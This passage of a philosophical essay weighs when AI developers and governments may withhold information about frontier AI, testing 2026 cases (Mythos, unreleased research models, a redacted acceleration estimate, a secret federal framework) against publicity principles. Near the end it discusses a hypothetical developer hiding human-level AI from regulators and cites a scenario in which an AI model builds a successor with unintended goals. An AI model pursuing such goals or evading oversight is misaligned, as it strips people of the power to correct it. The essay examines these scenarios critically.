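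An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good, and that plenty of pressures already discourage them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that defiance may have done more good than harm overall, but reply that the curse can still be a problem in particular cases. A more serious difficulty for AI companies is the assumption that everyone is trying to serve the common good. If a company profits from silence, its judgment is probably biased toward silence, and having more of its own managers vote won't correct that bias.

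### Weighing rivals against outside scrutiny

A lot can depend on a company's judgment of itself. Suppose a company is deciding whether to announce a new model now or hide it for six months. If it announces the model, outsiders may find a dangerous flaw, but rivals may also speed up and take more risks.

There is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, and the company's own team would miss half of such flaws. Outsiders would catch 40% of the flaws the team missed. An uncaught flaw would cause a disaster one time in four. Announcing the model therefore lowers the chance of disaster by 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1 percentage point.

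However, there is a 50% chance that the news would make rivals speed up. If they did, the chance of an equally bad disaster would rise by 1.2 percentage points. The expected increase is 0.6 percentage points, so the company should announce the model.

If the company instead estimates that its safety team would miss only one flaw in five, and nothing else changes, the benefit of publicity falls to 0.4 points and secrecy looks better. Publicity looks better again if Kokotajlo is right about rivals and there is only a 10% chance that the news would affect them.

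| Assumptions | Risk removed by outsiders | Risk added by rivals | Effect of announcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team misses half of flaws; rivals 50% likely to speed up | 1.0 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points safer |
| Team misses one in five; rivals 50% likely to speed up | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points riskier |
| Team misses one in five; rivals 10% likely to speed up | 0.4 points | 0.12 points | 0.28 points safer |

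If there is a 50% chance that rivals speed up, disclosure becomes the better choice when the team misses 30% of flaws. Nobody can measure the share of missed flaws precisely, and the company has several reasons to underestimate it. Secrecy protects its lead and spares it criticism, and people don't like to admit that their own team misses things. Bostrom also thinks developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about what it can do.

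The company could also show the model to a few outside experts who promise to keep it secret. Suppose they would catch 20% of the missed flaws, half as many as the wider world would. That would lower the risk by 0.5 points on the first estimate of the team's skill and by 0.2 on the second. If nobody leaks, it adds no risk from rivals, so it is better than telling nobody on either estimate. But the hospital's managers would still be unable to prepare, and the calculation leaves out people's claim to debate a danger they face.

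Outsiders have biases too. A rival may exaggerate the value of disclosure because it wants to know what the company has built, and people who have spent years looking for dangerous flaws may expect them everywhere. The estimates should therefore come from someone who can examine the model and has no stake in the result.

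## What studies show about the effects of publicity

Whether a company should announce a dangerous model depends partly on how publicity affects people's behavior. Defenders of publicity expect decision-makers to act better when others can see what they do, while defenders of secrecy expect them to posture and the public to become frightened. Researchers have tested both expectations, though rarely on AI companies.

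The studies examine different kinds of publicity. Suppose an AI company's managers meet to decide whether to warn hospitals about a new model. The company could release a record of the discussion, a statement of the managers' reasons, or the underlying facts, such as a test in which the model broke into hospital software. It could publish the test result and keep the meeting private, or broadcast a meeting in which nobody mentions the test. Most of the evidence against publicity is about making discussions public.

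### How an audience changes what people say

The political theorist Jon Elster argues that an audience improves debate through "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Suppose a politician wants a subsidy for a factory she partly owns. She can't tell a public meeting that she would like the money, so she has to say that the factory will create jobs. She is as selfish as before, but she can propose only what she can defend on general grounds.

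Someone who publicly defends her factory by saying it will create jobs then has to stay consistent with that argument. If a rival's factory would create more jobs, she will look like an opportunist if she opposes it. People also find it uncomfortable to keep saying things they don't believe, so she may come to believe her own argument. Elster expects fairer results on average. He thinks a few fair-minded people can be enough to start the process, especially if nobody knows who they are.

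Several studies cast doubt on the idea that publicity makes people appeal more to the common good. The political scientist Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union already appealed to the common good in private, and referred to their own interests more in public. The sociologist Nina Eliasoph found similarly that activists talked about justice in private but about themselves in front of an audience. Another study found public-spirited discussion in little-known EU committees.

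These findings may not apply to everyone, because the effect of publicity may depend on who is listening. When lobbyists speak in public, their audience includes the firms that pay them to represent an industry. In private, they have to persuade an official who has no reason to care about those firms' profits. When the head of an AI company speaks in public, the audience includes shareholders as well as hospital patients.

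Elster's argument also relies on the pressure to keep to positions taken in public, which others consider a defect. This pressure can hold a selfish speaker to a fair principle, but it can also stop an honest one from admitting a mistake. James Madison said that if the members of the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 had taken public positions at the start, they would have felt obliged to keep them. Because they met in secret, they could change their minds.

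The political theorist Simone Chambers points out another drawback of publicity. People speaking in public have to give reasons that they can defend and that a wide audience can accept, which is an improvement on private bargaining, but audiences also reward shallow or manipulative reasons. For example, a manager who would explain her doubts about a safety test to colleagues may tell a press conference only that the company takes safety seriously.

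### What happened when the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

The most detailed evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought nobody kept a record once the minutes were written. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts still existed. The committee agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and later extended this policy to new meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected a public record.

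Greenspan had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members of the Federal Open Market Committee became less willing to disagree. Their 2004 working paper of the same title reports this effect both for interest rates and for the committee's "bias", its leaning about future policy. They attribute the effect to career concerns, since a member who wants to look like an expert has a reason not to contradict other experts on the record.

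Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used Meade's records to compare how often voting members disagreed with Greenspan's proposal in 32 meetings before the change and 32 after it.

| Disagreements with the chairman | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, in discussion | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Presidents, in discussion | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors, in the formal vote | 16 | 2 | −88% |
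| Presidents, in the formal vote | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Altogether, members spoke against the proposal on 48 of 325 occasions before the change and 27 of 320 after it, a fall from about 15% to 8%. These counts may not be exact. Meade corrected *The FOMC* (2005), lowering its published rates of spoken disagreement, though she said her conclusions still held.

Some of the disagreement may have moved out of the official meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the governors discussed policy among themselves on the Monday before each meeting and exchanged ideas more freely there than in the official session. The presidents did not attend. Swank and colleagues think publication encouraged such pre-meetings, which would explain why disagreement fell so much further among the governors than among the presidents. If they are right, publication gave the public a record of a less important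 meeting and left the presidents out of part of the debate.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what the 19 members serving in 1993 said during the four years on either side of the change. Afterwards, when members discussed what to do about interest rates, they made on average 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but used 30% more words and 45% more numbers. An article on VoxEU describes the same shift from off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions to prepared statements.

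Other changes could explain some of these differences. The economy was different after 1993, and the Fed had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more.

Publicity changed how newer members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee spoke in meetings. In their reports on the state of the economy, which members could prepare in advance, newer members began to cite more figures and cover more topics than veterans did. The policy discussion was harder to prepare for, because Chairman Alan Greenspan spoke first and members had to respond to him. Newer members became quieter in this discussion. The number of questions they asked fell by more than it did for colleagues with 20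 more years at the Fed, and the difference equaled 52% of the average before publicity. Newer members also became less likely to disagree with Greenspan, though this effect was small.

Publicity seems to have made newer members both better prepared and more timid. To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues checked whether other members later discussed the topics that newer members raised. This happened more after 1993, which suggests that better preparation mattered at least as much as timidity. The measure isn't decisive, since a member who merely guessed what Greenspan would discuss next would also look influential. But leaving out the governors made the results stronger, so the Monday meetings probably don't explain them.

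These findings don't show whether the committee's advice got better or worse. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, investigate this using 5,570 recommendations made between 1970 and 2008. They too find that publicity reduced disagreement with the chair, by about 10 percentage points among governors, who had previously disagreed 29% of the time. But they estimate that it also made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, because advice improved in recessions by more than it worsened in booms.

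Their explanation resembles Elster's. Some members habitually favoured high or low interest rates, and once they expected the public to read their words, they suppressed this bias to look competent and impartial. The estimate relies heavily on a mathematical model to infer what each member knew and which policy was right. Still, it shows why a fall in disagreement needn't mean worse decisions.

*Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (Gardner and Woolley, 2017) examines transcripts of the Fed's policy committee meetings from 1978 to 2007 and finds that leadership affected how members deliberated more than transparency did. There is good evidence that publicity made these meetings stiffer, but little evidence that it made the committee's decisions worse.

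### The case for closed legislatures

Kogelmann thinks legislators would also do better with less publicity. In *Secret Government* (2021), he accepts that open debate helps citizens check whether anyone is representing them and makes it harder for special interests to capture a legislature. But voters tend to dislike politicians who change their positions. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, he argues that legislators who meet in private can change their minds and compromise without voters punishing them at the next election. In *Democracy Thrives in Darkness*, he also defends secret votes in the legislature, arguing that they serve political equality.

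Secret votes could protect legislators from lobbyists. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that lobbyists, like voters, can read a public voting record, and can punish legislators who defied them. But secret votes would also hide the record from voters, who have few other ways to tell whether their representative kept a promise.

Pitseys worked as a political adviser during the record-long negotiations over Belgium's government and constitution in 2010 and 2011. He accepts that publicity can damage a discussion. But he argues that conformity, posturing and crude bargaining can also occur behind closed doors, and that nobody has shown they are worse in public. He also objects that the negotiators would have to judge whether secrecy was improving their discussion, and that the public has no reason to leave that judgment to them. This objection applies more strongly to a company that profits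 from the secrecy it is judging.

Even if Kogelmann is right about legislatures, his argument concerns how people reach a decision, not whether they publish it. The Convention of 1787 met in secret, but it published the constitution, and Americans argued about the text for months before the states ratified it. If the convention had also kept the constitution secret, its defenders could not point to that public debate.

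### Whether openness makes people accept a decision

In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht, with Naurin and others, tested whether openness makes people more willing to accept decisions. Participants read short accounts of representatives making a decision at a school, which varied in how open the process was. Openness could increase acceptance, but representatives who met in private and then explained their decision carefully generally gained about as much acceptance as those who let people see the whole process. Full openness did better only when people saw something close to ideal deliberation.

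Openness can also make people less willing to accept a decision, as de Fine Licht found in an earlier experiment about setting priorities in health care. This may be because it shows them officials trading one patient's welfare against another's. She later found that the effect varied between policy areas and was hard to predict. Decisions about dangerous AI models involve similar trade-offs, so a company shouldn't count on openness to make it popular.

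These experiments measure "perceived legitimacy", meaning whether people regard a decision as rightful. They can't show whether anyone had the right to make the decision. If the AI company invented a moving story about why it kept its model secret, many people might wrongly accept the decision.

People also can't accept or reject a decision unless they know it was made. Everyone in the school experiment read about a decision, even if the representatives had met in private. The hospital's patients have never heard of the choice made there, so we can't infer anything from their lack of complaint. For AI companies, the most useful result is that a good explanation afterwards can produce much of the acceptance that an open meeting would. This makes it harder to argue that a company must hide its reasons to protect its discussions.

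### Whether warnings cause panic

The American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying disasters in the 1950s, concluded that panic is rare, though officials often give fear of it as their reason for having kept quiet. People do sometimes flee without regard for others, mostly when they think their last way out is closing. Far more often they stay calm and help those around them. People who hear a warning are more likely to doubt it and check with neighbours than to run, so those who issue warnings usually have more trouble getting people to act than keeping them calm.

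People can still overreact. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered roughly 3,400 people, but about 144,000 left. Most drove away in an orderly way to stay with relatives or friends, so even this was hardly a panic. Many said in a later survey that confusing information was one reason they left, so clearer facts would probably have kept more people at home.

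Banks are a harder case, because fear of a bank failure can help to cause one. In September 2007, news broke that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, and customers queued for hours to withdraw their savings. They had good reason to, because deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and anyone who waited risked losing money. The queues ended after the government promised, within days, to guarantee the deposits, so even the risk of a bank run seems to justify only a short delay in disclosure.

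How a company presents alarming information also matters. Pitseys cites psychological experiments in which people who received information without commentary focused most on whatever was unexpected, emotional or negative, even if it wasn't very relevant. A raw table of test results might therefore frighten hospital managers about the wrong thing. Adding an explanation and some advice would remedy this.

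Some direct evidence about AI comes from three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a possible catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. However, the experiments measured worry rather than behavior, and reading a headline in a survey is very different from learning that a particular model could shut down your own hospital.

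### What carries over to AI companies

The Federal Reserve studies support keeping some discussions inside an AI company private. An engineer who suspects a flaw in a safety test should be able to say so before she is sure, and a junior colleague should be able to contradict the head of research. Both may keep quiet if they expect their words to be made public.

The studies give much less support for hiding what the engineers found. The researchers compared the committee's private and public discussions, but anyone could look up the inflation and unemployment figures in both cases. Nothing in their results suggests that hiding those figures would have improved anyone's advice.

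The Bank of England has tried to get the benefits of both privacy and publicity. Members of its interest-rate committee came to debate freely on the first day of each meeting and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not transcripts of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve, because members have already done their thinking by the second day and have good reason to prepare well. An AI company could similarly keep its debates private and publish its test results, its decision and its reasons, though it would have to publish them within weeks instead of years for the hospital to benefit.

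But publishing results may also affect which tests a company runs. Newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee gathered more data once they expected an audience, because knowing more made them look good. An AI company, however, might prefer not to look for dangers, because it would have to announce any it found. A duty to publish results therefore needs to come with a duty to test, like the one Gabriel defends.

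## Withheld AI capabilities put to the tests

During 2026, AI companies and the US government withheld several important facts about the most capable AI systems. Enough has since come out about four of these decisions to withhold information that we can judge them by the standards that Kant, Rawls and their opponents proposed. A fifth, hypothetical case adds the motive for secrecy that critics fear most.

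Four tests apply to each case:

- Under Kant's test, as Luban repaired it, secrecy is a bad sign if announcing the policy would defeat it and the people who defeated it would have good reason to.
- Second-order publicity requires a public rule that permits the secret and forbids some others.
- Rawls's second level requires that people can know the beliefs about the world behind a decision that affects them.
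- An esoteric consequentialist approves of secrecy if no alternative would have better results, even if nobody could defend it in public.

The result often depends on how much detail the maxim includes, so it helps to state each maxim both broadly and narrowly.

### Claude Mythos Preview before and after its announcement

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of its Mythos model on February 24, 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. The company announced the model in April and reported a leap in hacking ability, but offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic's use of the model for at least five weeks before announcing it should be judged separately from its decision to restrict access once the model's existence was public.

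The broad maxim for the unannounced weeks is "we will try out new models ourselves before we announce them", which any company could publish without losing anything. The narrow maxim is "we will use a model that is unusually good at hacking for several weeks without telling the people it could endanger", and whether it passes Kant's test depends on the purpose of the silence. If Anthropic wanted time to find out what the model could do, or to help software makers repair flaws, an early announcement would have upset the plan mainly by alerting criminals, whose reasons carry no weight. If it wanted to avoid objections for several weeks, an announcement would have defeated the plan by informing people who were entitled to object. Anthropic announced the model before any general release, which fits the first purpose better, so the weeks of silence probably pass.

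Second-order publicity is more doubtful. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave as grounds for removing text from the public version that it would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. This rule is public, but it covers only what the company may leave out of a report. It doesn't limit how long staff may use a model before a report is published, and a rule for the weeks before the model is announced would need such a deadline.

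Some outsiders may have known about the model during that time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, which overlaps with the first three weeks of Mythos's internal use. This limited disclosure is better than nothing, but a hospital manager could not have read METR's findings at the time.

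The unannounced weeks fail at Rawls's second level. Anthropic based its decision to use the model on beliefs about its capabilities and safety that the people at risk had no access to. When the company published its assessment in April, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted to errors that it thought would be unacceptable with a more capable model. People might reasonably have wanted to know both things in March.

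An esoteric consequentialist would probably approve of a short silence. While only Anthropic's staff had the model and nobody had stolen it, a hospital lost little by waiting a few weeks to hear about it. The company could use that time to learn what to warn people about. The consequentialist's case for silence weakens with every month, because thieves have more time to try to steal the model and hospitals patch their systems later.

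The announced restriction is much easier to defend. The broad maxim is "we will not sell dangerous tools to everyone". The narrow one is "we will publish what this model can do, but let only selected partners use it, because others could misuse it". The narrow maxim passes Kant's test because Anthropic announced it and the restriction still worked. The restriction also satisfies second-order publicity and, except for the redacted passages, Rawls's second level, since people could learn that the model existed, roughly what it could do and why they couldn't have it.

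The consequentialist is the most likely to object here. AI Futures Notes, written when Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, tentatively argues that the company should have released it soon after training. A model that does AI research inside a company can shape the goals of later models, so delaying public release may do nothing to reduce the worst danger. Meanwhile, the public falls further behind in understanding what AI can do. On this view, a company shouldn't delay release unless it also slows development and its own use of the model.

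AI Futures Notes concedes that a public release may help criminals and that rivals can use a released model to speed up their own research. For a hospital in 2026, the delay was probably good, because its managers could hear about the danger before every criminal had the tool. That judgment depends on results that reasonable people could estimate differently, but none of them could complain that Anthropic had hidden the restriction.

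### Research models known by their results

In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) adds that unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

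Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their newest models. Some think future models should stay inside the companies, while others would stop training new ones. Several employees said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

The public therefore knows that these models exist and that they can do impressive mathematics. This is another instance of Pozen's problem of specification, because a proof about prime numbers does not show whether the same model could shut down a hospital.

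Almost nobody would object to the broad maxim "we will publish results from models we have not released". A suspicious reader might describe the same policy more narrowly as "we will publish what our research models achieve and keep quiet about what worries our own staff". If a company announced the narrow maxim, people would stop treating its good news as a fair sample, and legislators might demand the withheld findings. Both reactions would be justified, so the narrow maxim fails Kant's test.

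Attributing that maxim to Anthropic without qualification would be unfair. In August the company had disclosed a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release. Its head of alignment, who works on making models act as intended, wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. A spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". METR had made much the same argument in 2025, contrasting AI models with products such as cars and toys, which companies test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow releases, but these are less reassuring about models that a company may never release.

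The results for second-order publicity are mixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on which unreleased models it covers and what the company redacts, so the public has a rule to debate. But the report covers events only up to July 15. If the company finished the model behind the Riemann proof after that date, readers had no official account of the model's risks when they heard about the proof.

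On Rawls's second level, the staff's belief that nobody yet knows how to control the strongest models matters most. It is a general belief with consequences for everyone. Some leaders had said it publicly, but people learned how widely the staff shared it only because some employees talked to a reporter. Employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and executives may honestly disagree with them, but a company can publish that disagreement without settling it.

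Once Anthropic had published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, every rival knew that a model could do mathematics at that level. A consequentialist could therefore no longer defend silence about that capability in the usual way, by arguing that the news would speed up rivals. Silence could still protect the company's methods, and there might be a separate reason to keep quiet about something like pathogen design. But it is hard to see what good came from leaving people to guess about the model's general risks.

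### How far ahead the internal models are

Few people outside the companies can measure the gap between internal and public models. The best figures come from Anthropic's August report, which compares an internal model called "Model 2" with Mythos 5, the company's top model at the time. Staff used both heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

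In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Mowshowitz discusses two measurements. One is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress.

The other is CoBench, a set of problems from Anthropic's own work that its staff had already solved. A model's score is the share of problems whose root cause it can find. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level.

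These results give very different impressions of the same model. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the gap because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it a full range of general skills. CoBench may overstate the gap because Anthropic left out the problems that the earlier Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mythos 5 could presumably solve most of those too, so including them would have raised both scores and narrowed the gap. Anthropic also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

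Both figures are for one company in July. Mills's sources said in November that the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were "far more powerful" than the released ones, but gave no measurement.

How long outsiders wait for a model is a separate question from how far ahead it is. When AI Futures Notes wrote about Mythos Preview, the model had been in internal use for four months and was still not on general release, yet Model 2's lead on the index was only about a month. A company can withhold a model for a long time without getting far ahead of what it sells, if it keeps improving both.

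People who see only released models may also misjudge how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) includes an estimate that Anthropic's current rate of progress is about 1.7 times the earlier rate, or about 1.9 times when recent internal models are counted. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies can run the same models with vastly more computing power than their customers can, so the gap in what the two groups can do is wider than the gap between their models.

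### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it when its models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic treats this as an early warning, not as proof of disaster, but it plans to have certain protections in place by then, including complete logs of critical development work that AI can search for signs of trouble. Whether the company has reached the threshold therefore affects what the public can expect of it.

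The public version of Anthropic's August report gave a different impression from a private version that METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

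METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

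Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since its best guess was below 2, but it left out the uncertainty. A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% short of the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Readers of the public version would have thought the threshold had not been reached, when the private version suggested that it might have been.

A factor of 2 may also be a larger change than it sounds. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, points out that faster researchers are only one source of progress, and that they still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Doubling overall progress might therefore require researchers to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times as fast once the easier discoveries run out. These estimates depend on a very simple economic model, but doubling progress surely takes more than doubling researchers'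 speed.

The broad maxim here is "we will leave confidential details out of public reports", which hardly anyone would dispute. The narrow one is "we will tell the public that we have not reached our warning threshold, and tell a reviewer in confidence that we may have". If the purpose was to reassure people, the policy fails Kant's test, because readers who knew what the reviewer was told would have good reason not to feel reassured. But there may have been no such purpose, since somebody condensing a long and uncertain analysis could easily write the public statement without wanting to mislead anyone. Kant's test doesn't catch carelessness of this kind because it applies to what people intend.

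Anthropic does fairly well on second-order publicity. It had published its grounds for redaction, it let METR see the private version, and METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. Although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, the difference between the versions became public about twelve weeks after the August report. It is less clear that the published grounds cover this omission. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's separate study of the company's research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR 2026), it said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. That is a fair reason to hide training data and internal metrics, but a poor reason to hide the words "it seems plausible", which contain no method to copy.

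The company more clearly failed the test at Rawls's second level. It believed that AI might already have doubled its pace, but the public could not learn this until November. People need to know general beliefs of this kind to judge decisions about AI.

The consequentialist should object as well, because Anthropic could have used METR's "roughly two", an obvious alternative that would have protected the same confidential figures and left readers better informed. Rivals could already read in the public report that AI was speeding up research significantly, so even this phrase probably wouldn't have alarmed them into going faster.

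### The unpublished American framework

In the summer of 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework that gives the government a 30-day preview of the most capable AI models. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had classified the benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers. The framework itself was not classified, but officials would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

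Calling participation "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. The government had already used export controls to delay one of Anthropic's models and had restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so a company might hesitate to refuse.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The nonprofit then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the government's "trusted partners", the legal authority for the framework, and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

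On October 30 the government withheld every record it had found on its AI pre-release review framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that there were 30 records, totalling 60 pages and including the seven-page framework. The refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

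Officials cited three exemptions for the framework: for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussion. The first is puzzling if Constantin was right that the framework was unclassified in August. The third normally protects discussion before a decision, and American courts have long refused to let agencies use it to hide the rules they actually apply.

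Different parts of the framework need different maxims. For the benchmarks, a fair maxim is "we will not publish the test questions, because companies could train their models to pass them". Schools treat exams the same way, and the maxim passes all four tests fairly easily, provided that people know which subjects the benchmarks cover. Secrecy is harder to justify for the thresholds. It would make it harder for companies to build models that stay just below the exact figure, but a threshold also reflects a judgment about how much danger the public should accept, and people may have good reason to object to that judgment. Officials could at least publish the kinds of danger they test for and roughly how serious a danger must be to cross the threshold.

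The framework's maxim can be stated broadly, as "we will keep secret whatever national security requires", which forbids almost nothing, or narrowly, as "we will ask companies to follow terms that the public may not read". Publishing the terms would hardly stop the framework from working, since three of the companies most likely to follow them had already seen a draft. So the framework may well pass Kant's test. Hiding it is a separate policy, and whether that passes depends on its purpose. Marcus points out that President Trump was loudly opposing AI regulation while his administration regulated AI. If officials hid the framework to keep voters from noticing this, the policy fails because voters would have every right to object, but it may pass if officials feared that the terms would reveal weaknesses to another country.

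The government clearly and completely fails the test of second-order publicity, because officials hid the rule itself. They also withheld everything they had found on its legal authority. The index that accompanied the refusal gave some records' titles, dates and lengths, so outsiders know more than they would from a Glomar reply, but not enough to debate the rule.

The framework fails on Rawls's second level for a similar reason. People can't know which dangers officials take seriously or why they think 30 days is long enough to look for them. Unlike a company, an elected government can reply that citizens can authorise it to decide some matters in secret, as Mokrosinska argues. But citizens do this through laws, and when the government won't say which law it is relying on, they can't tell whether they gave it this power.

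A consequentialist would support keeping the benchmarks secret, but probably not the framework's text. An adversary might learn something from the text about which attacks the government fears most. But while the text is secret, outside experts can't point out a danger it overlooks, and seven pages of terms are unlikely to contain secrets valuable enough to justify losing that scrutiny.

### A developer that fears being stopped

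Suppose a developer has built an AI system that matches the best human experts at every cognitive task. Its executives believe that the system is safe and will cure many diseases. They also believe that a frightened legislature would shut the project down if people found out. So they tell nobody and use the system to build a better one.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a model called Agent-4 takes over AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor whose goals its makers never intended. Only the leading company and a few senior officials see the rapid progress, while the public uses models that are months behind. AI Futures Notes gives this as one reason why nobody in the scenario takes effective action.

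The executives might state their maxim as "we will withhold information when releasing it would do more harm than good", which anyone could announce. The narrower version, "we will hide our system until nobody can stop us from using it", clearly fails Kant's test, because announcing it would prompt the intervention that the executives want to avoid, and legislators would be within their rights to intervene.

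The executives could compare themselves to the family hiding refugees in the attic, who also keep quiet because someone would stop them. They think the legislature is as wrong about AI as the soldiers are about the refugees. But the soldiers have no right to kill anyone, whereas a legislature has a right to regulate a dangerous industry, even if it does so badly.

Kant's test is easier for powerful actors to pass, so the result here depends on when we apply it. If the secrecy succeeds, the developer may be able to announce everything and carry on, and the same project would then pass. The test gives a sensible result only if we apply it at the start, while other people can still intervene.

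The developer also fails the test of second-order publicity. It can't publish a rule that it hides any system people would want to stop, because regulators who read the rule would treat silence as a reason to inspect. It can't brief a regulator in confidence either, because the regulator might act. In each of the four real cases, at least a few outsiders knew something about what was happening, whereas this developer has to keep out anyone with the power to object.

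Rawls's second level gives the same result. The public doesn't know that the system exists or that machines can now do most mental work. People choose careers, take out loans and vote on schools in the belief that human skills will be as scarce in ten years as they are today, and the executives let them do so while knowing that this belief is false.

Only the consequentialist might approve of hiding the system. If the system is safe and a ban would lead to millions of deaths, hiding it has the best results, and on Sidgwick's view it may be right to hide it and also right for a court to punish the executives afterwards. But the executives would need to be very sure that the system is safe. Suppose that going ahead gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 20 if it isn't, and that an announcement would stop the project in either case. If *p* is the chance that the system is safe, secrecy is better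 only when *p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), so *p* has to exceed 20/21, or about 95%.

The numbers are invented, but a disaster that affects everyone could easily be more than 20 times as bad as the loss of one project's benefits. Few people should trust their own judgment to that degree about something they have spent years building and expect to profit from. An announcement might also lead to an inspection or a delay instead of a ban, which would keep most of the benefit and remove some of the danger, so the confidence needed to justify secrecy would be higher still. This secrecy could be right by consequentialist standards in some cases, but the executives would have great difficulty telling whether theirs was one of them.

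### Where the tests disagree

The table gives verdicts on the narrow maxims. All the broad maxims would survive being announced, which mostly shows that they rule out little.

| Case | Kant's test | Second-order publicity | Rawls's second level | Esoteric consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos before its announcement | Probably passes | Doubtful, since the redaction rule sets no deadline | Fails until April | Probably passes if the silence is short |
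| Mythos after its announcement | Passes | Passes | Mostly passes | Disputed |
| Research models known by their results | Fails if the company is hiding its worries | Partly passes, with a delay of months | Partly fails | Passes for methods, but probably not for risks |
| Public wording on the pace of research | Fails if the purpose was to reassure | Partly passes | Fails until November | Probably fails |
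| Unpublished US framework | Depends on why officials hid it | Fails | Fails | Passes for benchmarks, but probably not for the text |
| Hidden human-level AI | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes only if the developer is right |

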